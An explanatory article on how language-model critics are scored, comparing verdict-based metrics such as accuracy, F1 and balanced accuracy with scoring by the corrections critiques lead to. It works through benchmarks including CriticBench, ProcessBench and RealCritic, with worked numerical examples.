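# Judging AI critics by their verdicts or by the corrections they lead to

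## What is a critic, and what are the two ways of scoring one?

A critic is a language model (a text-generating program like the one behind ChatGPT) that reviews an answer and points out its errors. The answer may come from another model or from the critic itself. Developers use critics because language models still make mistakes in mathematics, code and reasoning, and people cannot check every answer.

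Researchers score critics in two ways. They can compare the critic's verdicts on answers, "correct" or "incorrect", with the known truth. Or they can give the critic's comments to a model, have it revise the answers, and count how many are right afterwards. The two scores can disagree, even though spotting mistakes should help fix them, because a critic can spot a mistake without explaining it, and the revising model can ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

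### What a critic produces

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a language model acting as a critic of its own solution. A shopper buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon, and the task is to find the cost of each razor. The model, PaLM 2, charged her for both packs, subtracted the coupon, divided the remaining $6 by eight razors and answered 75 cents. When the researchers then had it act as the critic, it wrote that the solution had overlooked the free pack, so that she paid $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each, and it ended with the judgment "incorrect".

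The written analysis is the critique, and the one-word judgment is the verdict. This critique also includes the calculation that gives 25 cents, so whoever revises the answer only has to copy the figure. It is often this hard to tell where a critique ends and a correction begins.

Some researchers ask the critic to write the correction itself. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instructs the critic to go through a solution step by step, stop at the first error, and describe what it is and what caused it. The critic then declares the whole solution correct or incorrect and gives the number of the first faulty step. Last, it rewrites the solution, keeping the steps before the error and continuing correctly from there. Other critics give a score on a scale or choose the better of two answers. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests both of these alongside written feedback.

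Researchers call it self-critique when a model reviews its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer would not give the correct one in the first place. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) answer that on many questions a model has the knowledge it needs but fails to use it at the first attempt. For instance, a strong model can often fill in a missing part of a proof that it could not have written from scratch. If they are right, a second look could help the model use that knowledge, but the model may still not know which of its answers need one.

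### Uses

The simplest use of a critic is a model revising its own work. In the usual loop, which Huang and colleagues describe, three prompts have the model answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer the question again with the feedback attached. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that users also asked for some kind of revision in about 10% of the 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

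Lee and colleagues also measured how much a model gains from knowing what to revise. They gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems, each graded against a checklist of things a good answer should contain, and let every model revise up to its fifth turn. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% after gaining only 1.8 points from revising. When the models were told which checklist items they had missed, most of the large ones passed 90% by the fifth turn. Part of that improvement is to be expected, since the feedback listed the same items used for grading. But it suggests that strong models of 2025 could fix an answer once told what was missing, and that a good critic's job would be to tell them.

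Agents, or models that carry out tasks over many steps, check their work in a similar way. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. These agents tried to verify finished work in 99.5% of cases.

Developers also give the critic's job to a separate member of a team. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner–executor–reviewer design, in which one model breaks the problem up, another produces a candidate answer, and a reviewer decides whether to submit it or send it back. Designers expect a dedicated review stage to correct wrong answers on hard problems. Separate roles also let a developer manage cost by using an expensive model in one role and a cheap one in another.

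The remaining use is in training, where developers have a critic score a model's answers and then train the model on the better ones. No one has to revise the answers, so a critic with accurate scores would be good enough even if its explanations were useless. Explanations matter much more in the revising loop.

### Scoring the verdict

To score verdicts, researchers need a set of answers whose correctness they already know. Luo and colleagues checked numerical answers in mathematics against the answer key, and checked code with unit tests (small programs that check whether the code does what it should). The critic then judges each answer without seeing the key.

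Verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the key. It combines two different abilities, so researchers often measure them separately. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags as wrong. A critic can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, but its false alarm rate would then also be 100%, so neither number means much without the other. Some researchers also report precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong.

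The study of terminal agents shows how far these numbers can differ for the same systems. Averaged across the ten agents, about 93% of the errors that the agents' checks reported were real, and the checks reported no error in about 90% of correct candidates. Recall was only about 61%, so the checks missed nearly four in ten faulty candidates.

Verdicts can also change a lot with the wording of the prompt. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested Vicuna-13b, a small open model, on a set of answers of which 51.6% were wrong. The model flagged 22% of the answers as wrong when asked for a bare verdict and 4.8% when asked for an analysis first. Even if every flagged answer was wrong, its recall was at most about 43% with the first prompt and 9% with the second. Vicuna-13b is now an old and weak model, but prompts probably still affect verdicts, so a verdict score applies to a model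 together with its instructions.

### Scoring the correction

The other way is to score a critique by the correction it leads to. Tang and colleagues call this closed-loop scoring, a term from control theory, where a system feeds its output back in to measure its effect. The critic's text goes to a solver, the model that writes the revised answer, and the researchers check the revision against the answer key. The solver may be the critic itself, as in RealCritic, or a different model, in which case the result depends on both models. Open-loop scoring judges only the critique or the verdict.

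Every answer then falls into one of four groups:

- right before and right after the revision
- right before and wrong after
- wrong before and right after
- wrong both times

Huang and colleagues tracked revisions in much this way in 2023. After two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed its answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than it corrected a wrong one.

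An answer that stays wrong may be unchanged, or the solver may have replaced it with a different wrong answer. The second case is common. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) followed models that revised their answers after debating with other models or reviewing themselves. When a model detected an error in a wrong answer, the replacement was also wrong more than half the time in every group with enough cases to judge. In one of those groups, though, the figure was 53% and the margin of error extended below half.

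Papers report corrections and new errors as shares of different totals, which can make the same results look better or worse. The wrong-to-right rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right, and the right-to-wrong rate is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong. Kumar and colleagues instead report both as shares of all problems. Before they trained it to self-correct, a Gemini model they tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, got 52.6% right at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. It went from wrong to right on 4.6% of all problems and from right to wrong on 15.8%. That means it corrected about 10% of its initially wrong answers and spoiled 30% of its initially right ones.

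### Ten answers

Suppose a solver answers ten questions and gets six right. A critic reviews all ten answers and flags three of the four wrong ones and one of the six right ones.

| | Flagged as wrong | Passed as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (4) | 3 | 1 |
| Right answers (6) | 1 | 5 |

Eight of the critic's ten verdicts match the key (it flagged three wrong answers and passed five right ones), so its verdict accuracy is 80%. It flagged three of the four wrong answers, so its recall is 75%. It also flagged one of the six right answers, so its false alarm rate is about 17%.

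The solver then revises the four flagged answers and leaves the others alone. It corrects one of the three wrong answers and gets the other two wrong again. It also follows the mistaken criticism of the right answer and changes it to a wrong one. Six answers were right before the revision and six are right after it, so the net gain is zero.

With the same verdicts, the solver would have ended with nine right answers if it had corrected all three wrong ones and kept the right one. It would have ended with five if it had corrected none and still changed the right one to a wrong one. Verdict accuracy is 80% in all of these cases.

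A more cautious critic might flag just one of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Its verdict accuracy is lower, at 70%, and its recall is only 25%. But if the solver repairs that one answer, seven answers end up right, so this critic improves the results more despite its less accurate verdicts.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a similar case. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then each judged all 100 solutions, and Flash-Lite revised each one that a reviewer rejected. The verdict accuracies below follow from Tanveer's counts.

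| Reviewer | Wrong answers flagged (of 48) | Right answers flagged (of 52) | Verdict accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after revision (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 41 | 18 | 75% | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 78% | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 54% | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The solver reviewing itself caught far more errors than gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but helped less. It also flagged 18 right answers, which did little harm only because the solver left 15 of them unchanged. The three it changed all became wrong. Choosing between the two stronger reviewers by recall would therefore pick the less useful one. Verdict accuracy ranks all three reviewers in the same order as the final results, but the gap between the top two is three points in verdict accuracy and six in the final results.

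This is a small pilot with one solver, and I would not rely on the ranking because the difference in final accuracy between the top two reviewers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.238). The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. In addition, 16% of the reviews from gpt-oss-20b were unreadable and were counted as acceptances, so its recall may be understated.

### History

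Early benchmarks kept the two kinds of score apart. In October 2023 Luo and colleagues released the first benchmark called CriticBench, which checked verdicts against the answer key. Lin and colleagues released a second CriticBench in February 2024, which tested critique and correction separately. It scored flags by a combination of precision and recall, and corrections by accuracy. CriticEval, also from 2024, scored feedback by how closely the critic's ratings tracked human ratings, and corrections in mathematics and code by how many passed a check. In January 2025 Tang and colleagues proposed judging a critique by the correction it leads to, because a model can get the verdict right without offering useful analysis. Others soon used the idea to train critics. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic based on which revised answers are better, without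 grading the critique directly, whereas *RefCritic* (2025) and *Critique-RL* (2025) train critics both to judge correctly and to give helpful feedback.

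## What does verdict accuracy reward, and what does it miss?

Verdict accuracy rewards a critic for telling right answers from wrong ones, but not for explaining the errors. It also depends on how many of the test answers are wrong, so a critic with no skill can score well on some tests. Researchers have tackled this dependence by changing the formula, and have partly tackled the lack of credit for explanations by asking the critic where the error is.

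### How CriticBench scores a critic

The CriticBench that Lin and colleagues released in 2024 is a typical verdict test. It contains 3,825 answers to questions from 15 existing datasets, which cover mathematics, commonsense, symbolic puzzles, code and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Scoring takes four steps:

1. A model answers the question. Eight models from the GPT, LLaMA and Vicuna families wrote the answers, and every critic reviews the same set.
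2. The researchers label each answer correct or wrong.
3. The critic reads the question and the answer, writes a critique and ends with the verdict "correct" or "wrong".
4. The researchers compare the verdict with the label. They do not grade the critique.

The second step is harder than it looks. One question asks how long two machines will take to make ten yo-yos if one makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and the other every 9. The model chose the correct letter, C, but gave its value as 120 minutes instead of 36. An automatic check matched the letter and accepted the answer. Lin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 check the labels too, and people settled the disagreements. GPT-4 and the human reviewer both rejected this answer. Without that review, a critic that spotted the mistake would have lost credit.

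Lin and colleagues recognize that a verdict is only a stand-in for the whole critique, but they defend using it. They say that detailed grading criteria don't suit every task, human ratings are expensive, and GPT-4's ratings may contain errors and biases. They also argue that judging whether there is an error is the most important part of a critique in reasoning tasks. This argument is fair if someone only wants to know which answers to trust, but weaker if someone has to correct them.

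### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

CriticBench's score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the flagged answers are wrong) and recall (how many of the wrong answers get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two, so a critic cannot make up for very low recall with perfect precision. For the critic in the ten-answer example, precision, recall and F1 are all 75%, while accuracy is 80%. Accuracy is higher because it includes the five correct answers the critic accepted, which F1 leaves out.

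Accuracy and F1 both change with the mix of right and wrong answers. A critic that always says "correct" gets 50% accuracy when half the answers are right and 90% when nine in ten are. A critic that always says "wrong" gets a high F1 when most answers are wrong, because its recall is 100% and its precision equals the share of wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues chose F1 partly to avoid problems with uneven mixes of right and wrong answers, but their own results still show the problem. On CriticBench, 51.6% of the answers are wrong, so a critic that always said "wrong" would score about 68 out of 100. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.04 and no other model passed 64. About two thirds of the answers to the mathematics questions are wrong, so always saying "wrong" would score about 80 there. GPT-4 scored 92.55 and the next best model 72.43. The other models may still have had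 some skill at spotting errors, but their F1 scores were lower than a critic with none would get.

The paper instead compares the models with random guessing, an easier bar. Guessing scores 50.80 overall, 57.08 in mathematics and 40.84 in symbolic puzzles. Guessing is equally bad in every domain, and the 16-point gap exists only because a larger share of the mathematics answers are wrong.

The table below applies the critic from the ten-answer example to three mixes, keeping its recall at 75% and its false alarm rate at about 17%.

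| Share of answers that are wrong | Critic's accuracy | Critic's F1 | Accuracy of always saying "correct" | F1 of always saying "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 46% | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 79% | 78% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 76% | 85% | 10% | 95% |

The critic scores lower than one of the two mindless strategies in both uneven rows, so a verdict score means little unless the researchers also report the mix.

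### Scores that ignore the mix

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging recall and the share of right answers that the critic passes, neither of which depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. The critic in the table has a balanced accuracy of 79% in every row, and both mindless strategies get 50%. Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate, gives the same information. It is 0 for a critic that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

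The choice of score can change which critic a developer picks. Collot and colleagues compare two models that each check 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain safety violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B catches 57% and passes 92%. B scores higher on accuracy (90% to 85%) and on F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Passing every response would have been 91.7% accurate, better than both judges.

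They also ran 100,000 simulations in which a developer picks one of three judges and uses it to rank five models by how often they misbehave. The developer picked the best judge 75.2% of the time using balanced accuracy, compared with 67.5% using accuracy and 61.7% using F1. The simulated judges' error rates were drawn at random from the whole range. Real judges' error rates probably aren't spread that way, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

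Balanced accuracy suits its intended purpose of comparing models, but it is less clearly right for a critic whose flags lead to revisions. Judge A flags 196 responses, of which 133 are acceptable. If a solver revised every flagged response, about two thirds of its revisions would be to responses that needed no repair. Judge B's false alarms also outnumber its correct flags, but there are only 69 of them, so a developer who worries about spoiling good answers could reasonably prefer B. For this use, the proportion of acceptable answers matters, so precision on a realistic set of answers would be more informative than balanced accuracy, which is designed to ignore that proportion.

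Reporting the two error rates separately also shows which way a critic leans. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) finds that language models used as judges tend to accept right answers reliably but miss many wrong ones, which it calls "agreeableness bias". Such a judge scores well on a test where most answers are right. The lean varies with the kind of model and task, however. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on reasoning in science and logic. They found that general language models flagged too many errors compared with process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution and tended to overlook errors instead.

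### Finding the first wrong step

A critic that guesses has an even chance of getting a verdict right on a balanced set, but it is much less likely to guess which step of a long solution is wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets a stricter test. Critics review 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and must either name the first wrong step or say that all the steps are correct.

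One solution is meant to find an angle with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign on the right-hand side. A critic gets credit only for naming the third step. If it blames the second step, it gets nothing, although its verdict that the solution is wrong would have earned full marks on CriticBench.

Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it count as correct. If a solution miscalculates x as 2 instead of 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still lead to a wrong result.

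Their F1 also uses a different formula from CriticBench's, so the two scores measure different things. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions where the critic names the right step, and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A critic that finds the right step in 40% of faulty solutions and passes 90% of sound ones scores about 55. A critic scores 0 if it always says "correct", because it never finds a faulty step, or if it always blames the first step, because it never passes a sound solution.

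When Zheng and colleagues released the benchmark in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 5.1. Scores were lower on harder problems. GPT-4o scored 79.2 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but 53.5 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

These labels have limits too. Zheng and colleagues had at least three mathematicians with doctoral-level training check each solution, and added up to two more when the first three disagreed. They threw out the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. Those may have been the hardest to judge, in which case the benchmark makes critics look somewhat better than they are.

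Researchers still use ProcessBench in 2026, mostly for process reward models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses it to test a new training method, and reports that a model trained on many step labels still did best overall. For general language models, recent work uses longer solutions. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses Hard2Verify instead of ProcessBench for this reason, and has the critic mark every step as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 scored 85.8 there on a balanced version of F1 and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, while the strongest process reward models scored between 35 and 60. GPT-5.4 dropped only to 83.9 with a different prompt, so its verdicts seem far steadier than those of the older Vicuna-13b. These scores are not comparable with ProcessBench scores because both the solutions and the formula differ.

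*AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies the same idea outside mathematics by measuring how often a critic finds the first mistake in a record of an agent using tools. It also scores the labels on every step, but that score gives long records more weight than short ones, and one early mistake can affect the labels of many later steps.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

ProcessBench also exposed a problem with scoring verdicts against final answers. Among solutions that reached the right final answer, human experts found a faulty step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On hard problems, models often reach the right answer despite an error that doesn't affect the result, or by relying on a step they never justify.

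Half of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions have the right final answer, but 259 of those contain faulty steps. A perfect critic of reasoning would flag those 259 as well as the 500 solutions with wrong answers. If the researchers checked its verdicts against the final answers alone, it would have a false alarm rate of 52% and a verdict accuracy of 74%, so a worse critic that checked only the final answers could score higher.

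If a test labels answers only by their final result, it misses faulty reasoning that reaches the right result. Whether this is a flaw depends on what people want from the critic. A faulty step matters to someone checking a proof, but not to a student who needs only the number. CriticBench partly avoids the problem by also labeling answers as wrong when the result is right but the reasoning is not.

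### How good are the critiques behind correct verdicts?

Even naming the right step does not show that the critic understood the error. To find out how often a correct verdict comes with a poor critique, Tang and colleagues had people read the critiques. They took 100 problems from the MATH portion of CriticBench, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the critic, and asked graduate students in science and engineering to judge its critiques. The students first read the problem, the reference solution and the answer under review. For each critique they then decided whether one particular fault was present. The fault depended on the answer and the verdict:

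| Answer | Verdict | The critique is poor if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | its analysis misses the true error |
| Correct | Correct | its analysis claims that a step is wrong |
| Wrong | Correct | its analysis points out an error, contradicting the verdict |
| Correct | Wrong | its analysis confirms every step, contradicting the verdict |

The results, as shares of all critiques, were:

| | Good critique | Poor critique | Total |
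|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict matched the label | 55.3% | 26.0% | 81.3% |
| Verdict did not match | 14.6% | 4.1% | 18.7% |

In Tang and colleagues' table, 86% of the poor critiques had a matching verdict (26.0 out of 30.1), so verdict matching would have accepted nearly all of them. The table does not support their summary that about 30% of low-quality critiques pass as high-quality. That figure fits either the share of critiques with a matching verdict that were poor (32%, or 26.0 out of 81.3) or the share of all critiques that were poor (30.1%).

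The 86% figure needs correcting because the students rated critiques with a wrong verdict very leniently, counting them as poor only if they contradicted themselves. A critique that called a wrong answer correct and gave a consistent but mistaken explanation of why every step was fine counted as good. As a result, 78% of critiques with a wrong verdict were rated good, compared with 68% of those with a right one. Counting every critique with a wrong verdict as poor, which seems more sensible, would lower the share of poor critiques that pass the verdict test from 86% to 58%.

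The 32% does not depend on that rule, so it is the more useful number, but it is still rough. The percentages correspond to 123 critiques rather than 100. Of those 123, 100 had a matching verdict, and 32 of those 100 were poor. With a sample that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 42%. The published table also combines critiques that caught errors with critiques that passed correct answers. A solver needs a good explanation mainly when the answer is wrong, and the share of poor critiques among caught errors could be higher or lower than 32%. The study also covers only one model from 2024, and a stronger critic from 2026 would probably explain its verdicts better.

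In CriticEval, Lan and colleagues have GPT-4 grade each written critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference that people have checked and revised. The reference is fixed at 8. They also score how closely a critic's ratings agree with people's, where 100 is perfect, and the two scores can rank critics differently. Claude-instant-1 wrote better critiques than GPT-3.5-turbo (5.88 against 5.21), but its ratings agreed less with people's (42.78 against 51.44). This supports the view that judging an answer and explaining its faults are partly separate skills. However, GPT-4 drafted the references as well as grading the critiques, which could favour some writing styles.

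### When a verdict is enough

Getting a verdict takes one call to the critic and no solver, so a difference in scores cannot come from one critic having a better solver. Researchers can also reuse the same labelled answers for every critic. Scoring by correction takes more computation because a solver must also revise an answer for every critique.

In some systems the critic's explanation has no use anyway. A developer can have the solver try again from scratch whenever the critic rejects an answer, without showing it the critique. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

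a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − r)]

where a is base accuracy, f is the critic's false alarm rate and r is its recall. With the critic from the ten-answer example and a base accuracy of 60%, this gives 83%. The solver needs about 1.7 attempts per question on average. The critic has raised accuracy by 23 points without explaining anything, as long as new attempts are as likely to be right as the first ones.

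That condition often fails because a solver tends to repeat its mistakes on questions it finds hard. On questions where only 20% of its attempts are right, only 45% of the answers the same critic accepts are right, and the solver needs about 2.7 attempts per accepted answer. Explaining the error might help more on these questions than another blind attempt.

Ranking works similarly. The solver writes several answers and the critic picks the best. Before ProcessBench, researchers often tested process reward models this way, by how much they improved another model's results. Zheng and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the model that writes the answers, which is a good reason to score the verdicts directly.

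Developers also use verdicts to estimate how often a model is right when they have no answer key. Even a fairly accurate critic can give misleading estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a critic that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of a model's answers are right, this critic accepts 45% of the total correctly and another 15% by mistake, so the model appears to be 60% accurate. A model that is 95% accurate appears to be 87% accurate. The estimate is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. Because both error rates are known in this example, developers could recover the true accuracy by subtracting 30 points from the apparent accuracy and dividing by 0.6. In practice they have to estimate those rates on a labelled sample, and any errors in the estimates carry over to the corrected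 figure.

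## How is a critic scored by the corrections it leads to?

A critic's score for corrections depends on which answers it reviews, who writes the corrections and what the researchers compare the result with. Most models tested on RealCritic, a benchmark from Tang and colleagues, made their own answers worse by reviewing them. The one exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, and part of its gain may come from a problem with how its first answers were graded.

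### Choosing the answers to review

Tang and colleagues started from 20 datasets and chose eight in which every question has a definite final answer. Five contain open-ended mathematics problems: GSM8K, MATH, College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The other three are multiple-choice tests, mostly in science: ARC-Challenge (school level), GPQA-diamond (graduate level) and MMLU-STEM. They sampled at most 300 questions from each to limit the cost.

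Six open models with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters then answered each question once. Tang and colleagues dropped the questions that every model got right and the answers in which a model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. That left 2,093 items, each a question with one solution to review. Of the solutions, 1,049 are wrong and 1,044 are right.

When several models got a question wrong, the researchers kept the strongest model's solution, because a weak model's mistakes often give a critic little to analyze. One question asks for the probability that three flips of a fair coin produce fewer than two heads. A very small model writes one sentence about the binomial coefficient and answers 1/6. A 72-billion-parameter model works through the outcomes but wrongly includes the three with exactly two heads, so it answers 7/8. A critic can point to that step and remove it,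 which gives the right answer of 1/2.

When several models got a question right, the researchers kept the weakest model's solution, because a strong model's correct solutions are too easy to approve. One question asks how many digits follow the decimal point in 1/2¹⁰. A large model writes out 0.0009765625 and counts ten digits. A small model also answers ten, but its method is to multiply the base by the number of digits in the base, which makes no sense. A critic that reads the small model's solution closely has good reason to reject it, even though the answer is right.

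### The prompt and the score

The critic receives the question, the solution and the instructions described earlier. If it accepts the solution, it fills in a template that repeats the original final answer. If it rejects the solution, it writes a correction that ends in a new final answer. Either way, the researchers compare the final answer with the key.

Tang and colleagues define the score as

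performance = E[ I(y_correction) ], where (y_critic, y_correction) ~ P(x, s, instructions)

Here x is a question, s is the solution under review, and P is the critic model, which writes the critique and the correction together. I equals 1 if the correction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E averages I over all questions. The verdict and the critique do not appear inside I, so they affect the score only through the correction.

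This avoids one problem with scoring verdicts against final answers. Suppose a critic rejects the small model's faulty reasoning about 1/2¹⁰, reasons correctly and arrives at ten. A verdict test that checks only final answers would count the rejection as a false alarm, but RealCritic gives full credit. The same rule also gives credit to a critic that objects to a correct solution, as long as it reaches the same answer.

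One of their examples shows a full round. Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, Shawn takes 24, and the question is how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. A model rounds Dennis's and Edward's 2.5 lawns down to two each and answers nine. It then reviews its own solution, writes that the rounding ignores that they are working together, calculates a combined rate of one lawn every 12 minutes, and changes the answer to ten. It scores 1 on this question.

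### Reviewing its own answers and other models' answers

RealCritic runs the same prompt in two main settings. In self-critique, each model reviews its own solutions, which differ between models, so the fair comparison is with that model's first attempt. In cross-critique, every model reviews the same 2,093 collected solutions, and the baseline is about 50%, the score of a critic that accepted all of them.

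The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight datasets with equal weight. The changes are as published and can differ by 0.1 from changes calculated from the rounded scores.

| Model | First attempt | After self-critique | Change | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | −4.3 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | −1.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | −5.1 | 58.7 |
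| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | −2.9 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | −4.6 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | +3.3 | 65.6 |

Five of the six models did worse after reviewing their own answers. Most of the loss came from two of the multiple-choice tests, GPQA and MMLU-STEM. On the other six datasets, none of the five lost more than 2.4 points on average, and Mistral-Large had no net change. The largest single drop was on MMLU-STEM, where Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 86.3% to 50.7%.

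Tang and colleagues suggest that self-critique is harder in specialized subjects that need deep knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with a model having just answered 86% of the questions correctly. The prompt may be part of the problem, since it labels every question a "math problem" and has no instruction to give an option's letter. But ARC is also multiple choice, and the same five models lost at most three points on it, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

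In cross-critique, all six models beat the 50% baseline on average, by between 5.1 and 15.6 points, but scores varied widely between datasets. On GSM8K they scored between 84.6% and 93.8%. On GPQA they scored between 26.8% and 44.7%, worse than a critic that accepted everything would have scored. A score below 50% means that a critic turned more right answers wrong than it corrected wrong ones.

Qwen2.5-72B probably also reviewed some of its own mistakes during cross-critique, because it supplied some of the solutions collected and the researchers preferred wrong solutions from the strongest model.

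Tang and colleagues also had the models critique repeatedly. After each round, they asked the critic whether it was sure, told it to do a fresh analysis, and scored the accuracy of its latest correction. LLaMA, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B-Math got steadily worse with each round, Qwen2.5-72B stayed about level, and o1-mini kept its gains. The follow-up prompt adds no information about the problem but hints that the previous critique was wrong, and a model may change its answer for that reason alone.

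This can also help by luck. In one example, an equation has the same 2,016 factors on both sides, and the task is to find the smallest number of factors that must be erased so that the equation has no real solutions. The solution under review gives 1,008. The first critique changes this to 2, and the second changes it to 2,016, which is correct. The critic therefore fails on this question if it is scored after one round but succeeds if it is scored after two.

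### Reviewing only wrong answers

Tang and colleagues prepared a separate set of only wrong solutions, so that a critic gets no credit for leaving right answers alone. On this set, LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 41.5%, Qwen2.5-72B scored 39.7% and Qwen2.5-72B-Math scored 37.5%. The three models repaired between 74% and 85% of the wrong answers on GSM8K, but only 16% to 18% on Minerva Math and 18% to 20% on OlympiadBench.

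A critic that accepts every answer scores zero here, but on multiple-choice questions a critic can score above zero by guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so a critic that rejected every answer and picked one of the other three at random would get about 33%. The three models scored between 16% and 22%, less than guessing would get, so they probably accepted many of the wrong answers.

Like recall, the set also favours suspicious critics, because it contains no right answers for them to spoil.

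### Are o1-mini's gains real?

o1-mini was the only model that improved its own answers on average, and Tang and colleagues suggest that its design or training may suit it to self-reflection. Its largest gains came on ARC (19.4 points) and College Math (24.0 points), and its first attempts on both were strangely poor. It got 68.1% on ARC, where the other five models scored between 86.7% and 94.3%. On College Math it got 20.1%, about half of what the others managed.

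Other test results make it doubtful that o1-mini was that weak. When OpenAI announced the model, it reported a score of 85.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 88.7% for GPT-4o. That gap is 3.5 points, compared with 24 on ARC in RealCritic. *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of undergraduate mathematics, ranked o1-mini first of 23 models. The model solved all three versions of 56.3% of the problems, each with different numbers. College Math uses other problems, but a model that leads one undergraduate mathematics test should not finish far behind GPT-4o on another.

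The format of the answers is a likely cause. The prompt for the first attempt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, but the solution to the mowing problem, written by an unnamed model, ends with "Answer: 9" and no box. Tang and colleagues built their code on that of Qwen2.5-Math. Graders of this kind typically search for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", and otherwise take the last number in the text. They would still mark an unboxed 9 as correct, but might not do the same for an unboxed letter or formula.

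The critique template ends with the phrase "the final answer is". If o1-mini had given a right answer in a form the grader could not parse, it could have accepted its own solution, repeated the answer in the template and earned a point. RealCritic would count this as a correction, although the original answer was already right.

Truncation is a less likely cause because Tang and colleagues ran o1-mini on its default settings, while they limited the other models to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words).

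In a follow-up paper, *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had o1-mini review Qwen2.5-72B's answers to the same benchmark. This partly tests whether o1-mini is good at repairing answers on ARC and College Math, because if it is, it should improve Qwen's answers too.

| Accuracy (%) | ARC | College Math | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
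| o1-mini, first attempt | 68.1 | 20.1 | 81.3 | 49.4 |
| o1-mini, after reviewing itself | 87.5 | 44.1 | 91.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, first attempt | 94.3 | 46.2 | 82.5 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, after o1-mini's review | 93.9 | 47.0 | 89.9 | 53.6 |

On ARC and College Math, o1-mini's review changed Qwen's scores by less than a point. Reviewing its own answers only brought o1-mini up to roughly the level of the other models' first attempts on College Math, and slightly below that level on ARC. On MATH and OlympiadBench, its review raised Qwen's scores by 7.4 and 9.4 points, about as much as it gained from reviewing its own answers. Qwen's first-attempt scores come from the original paper and its reviewed scores from the follow-up, so small differences mean little.

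This is only a suspicion. GPQA and MMLU-STEM are also multiple choice, and o1-mini's first attempts there look normal. Its 56.3% on GPQA is close to the 60.0% that OpenAI reported. A formatting problem would have to affect only some datasets, which is possible if the grader handles them differently. Regrading o1-mini's first answers by hand could settle the question.

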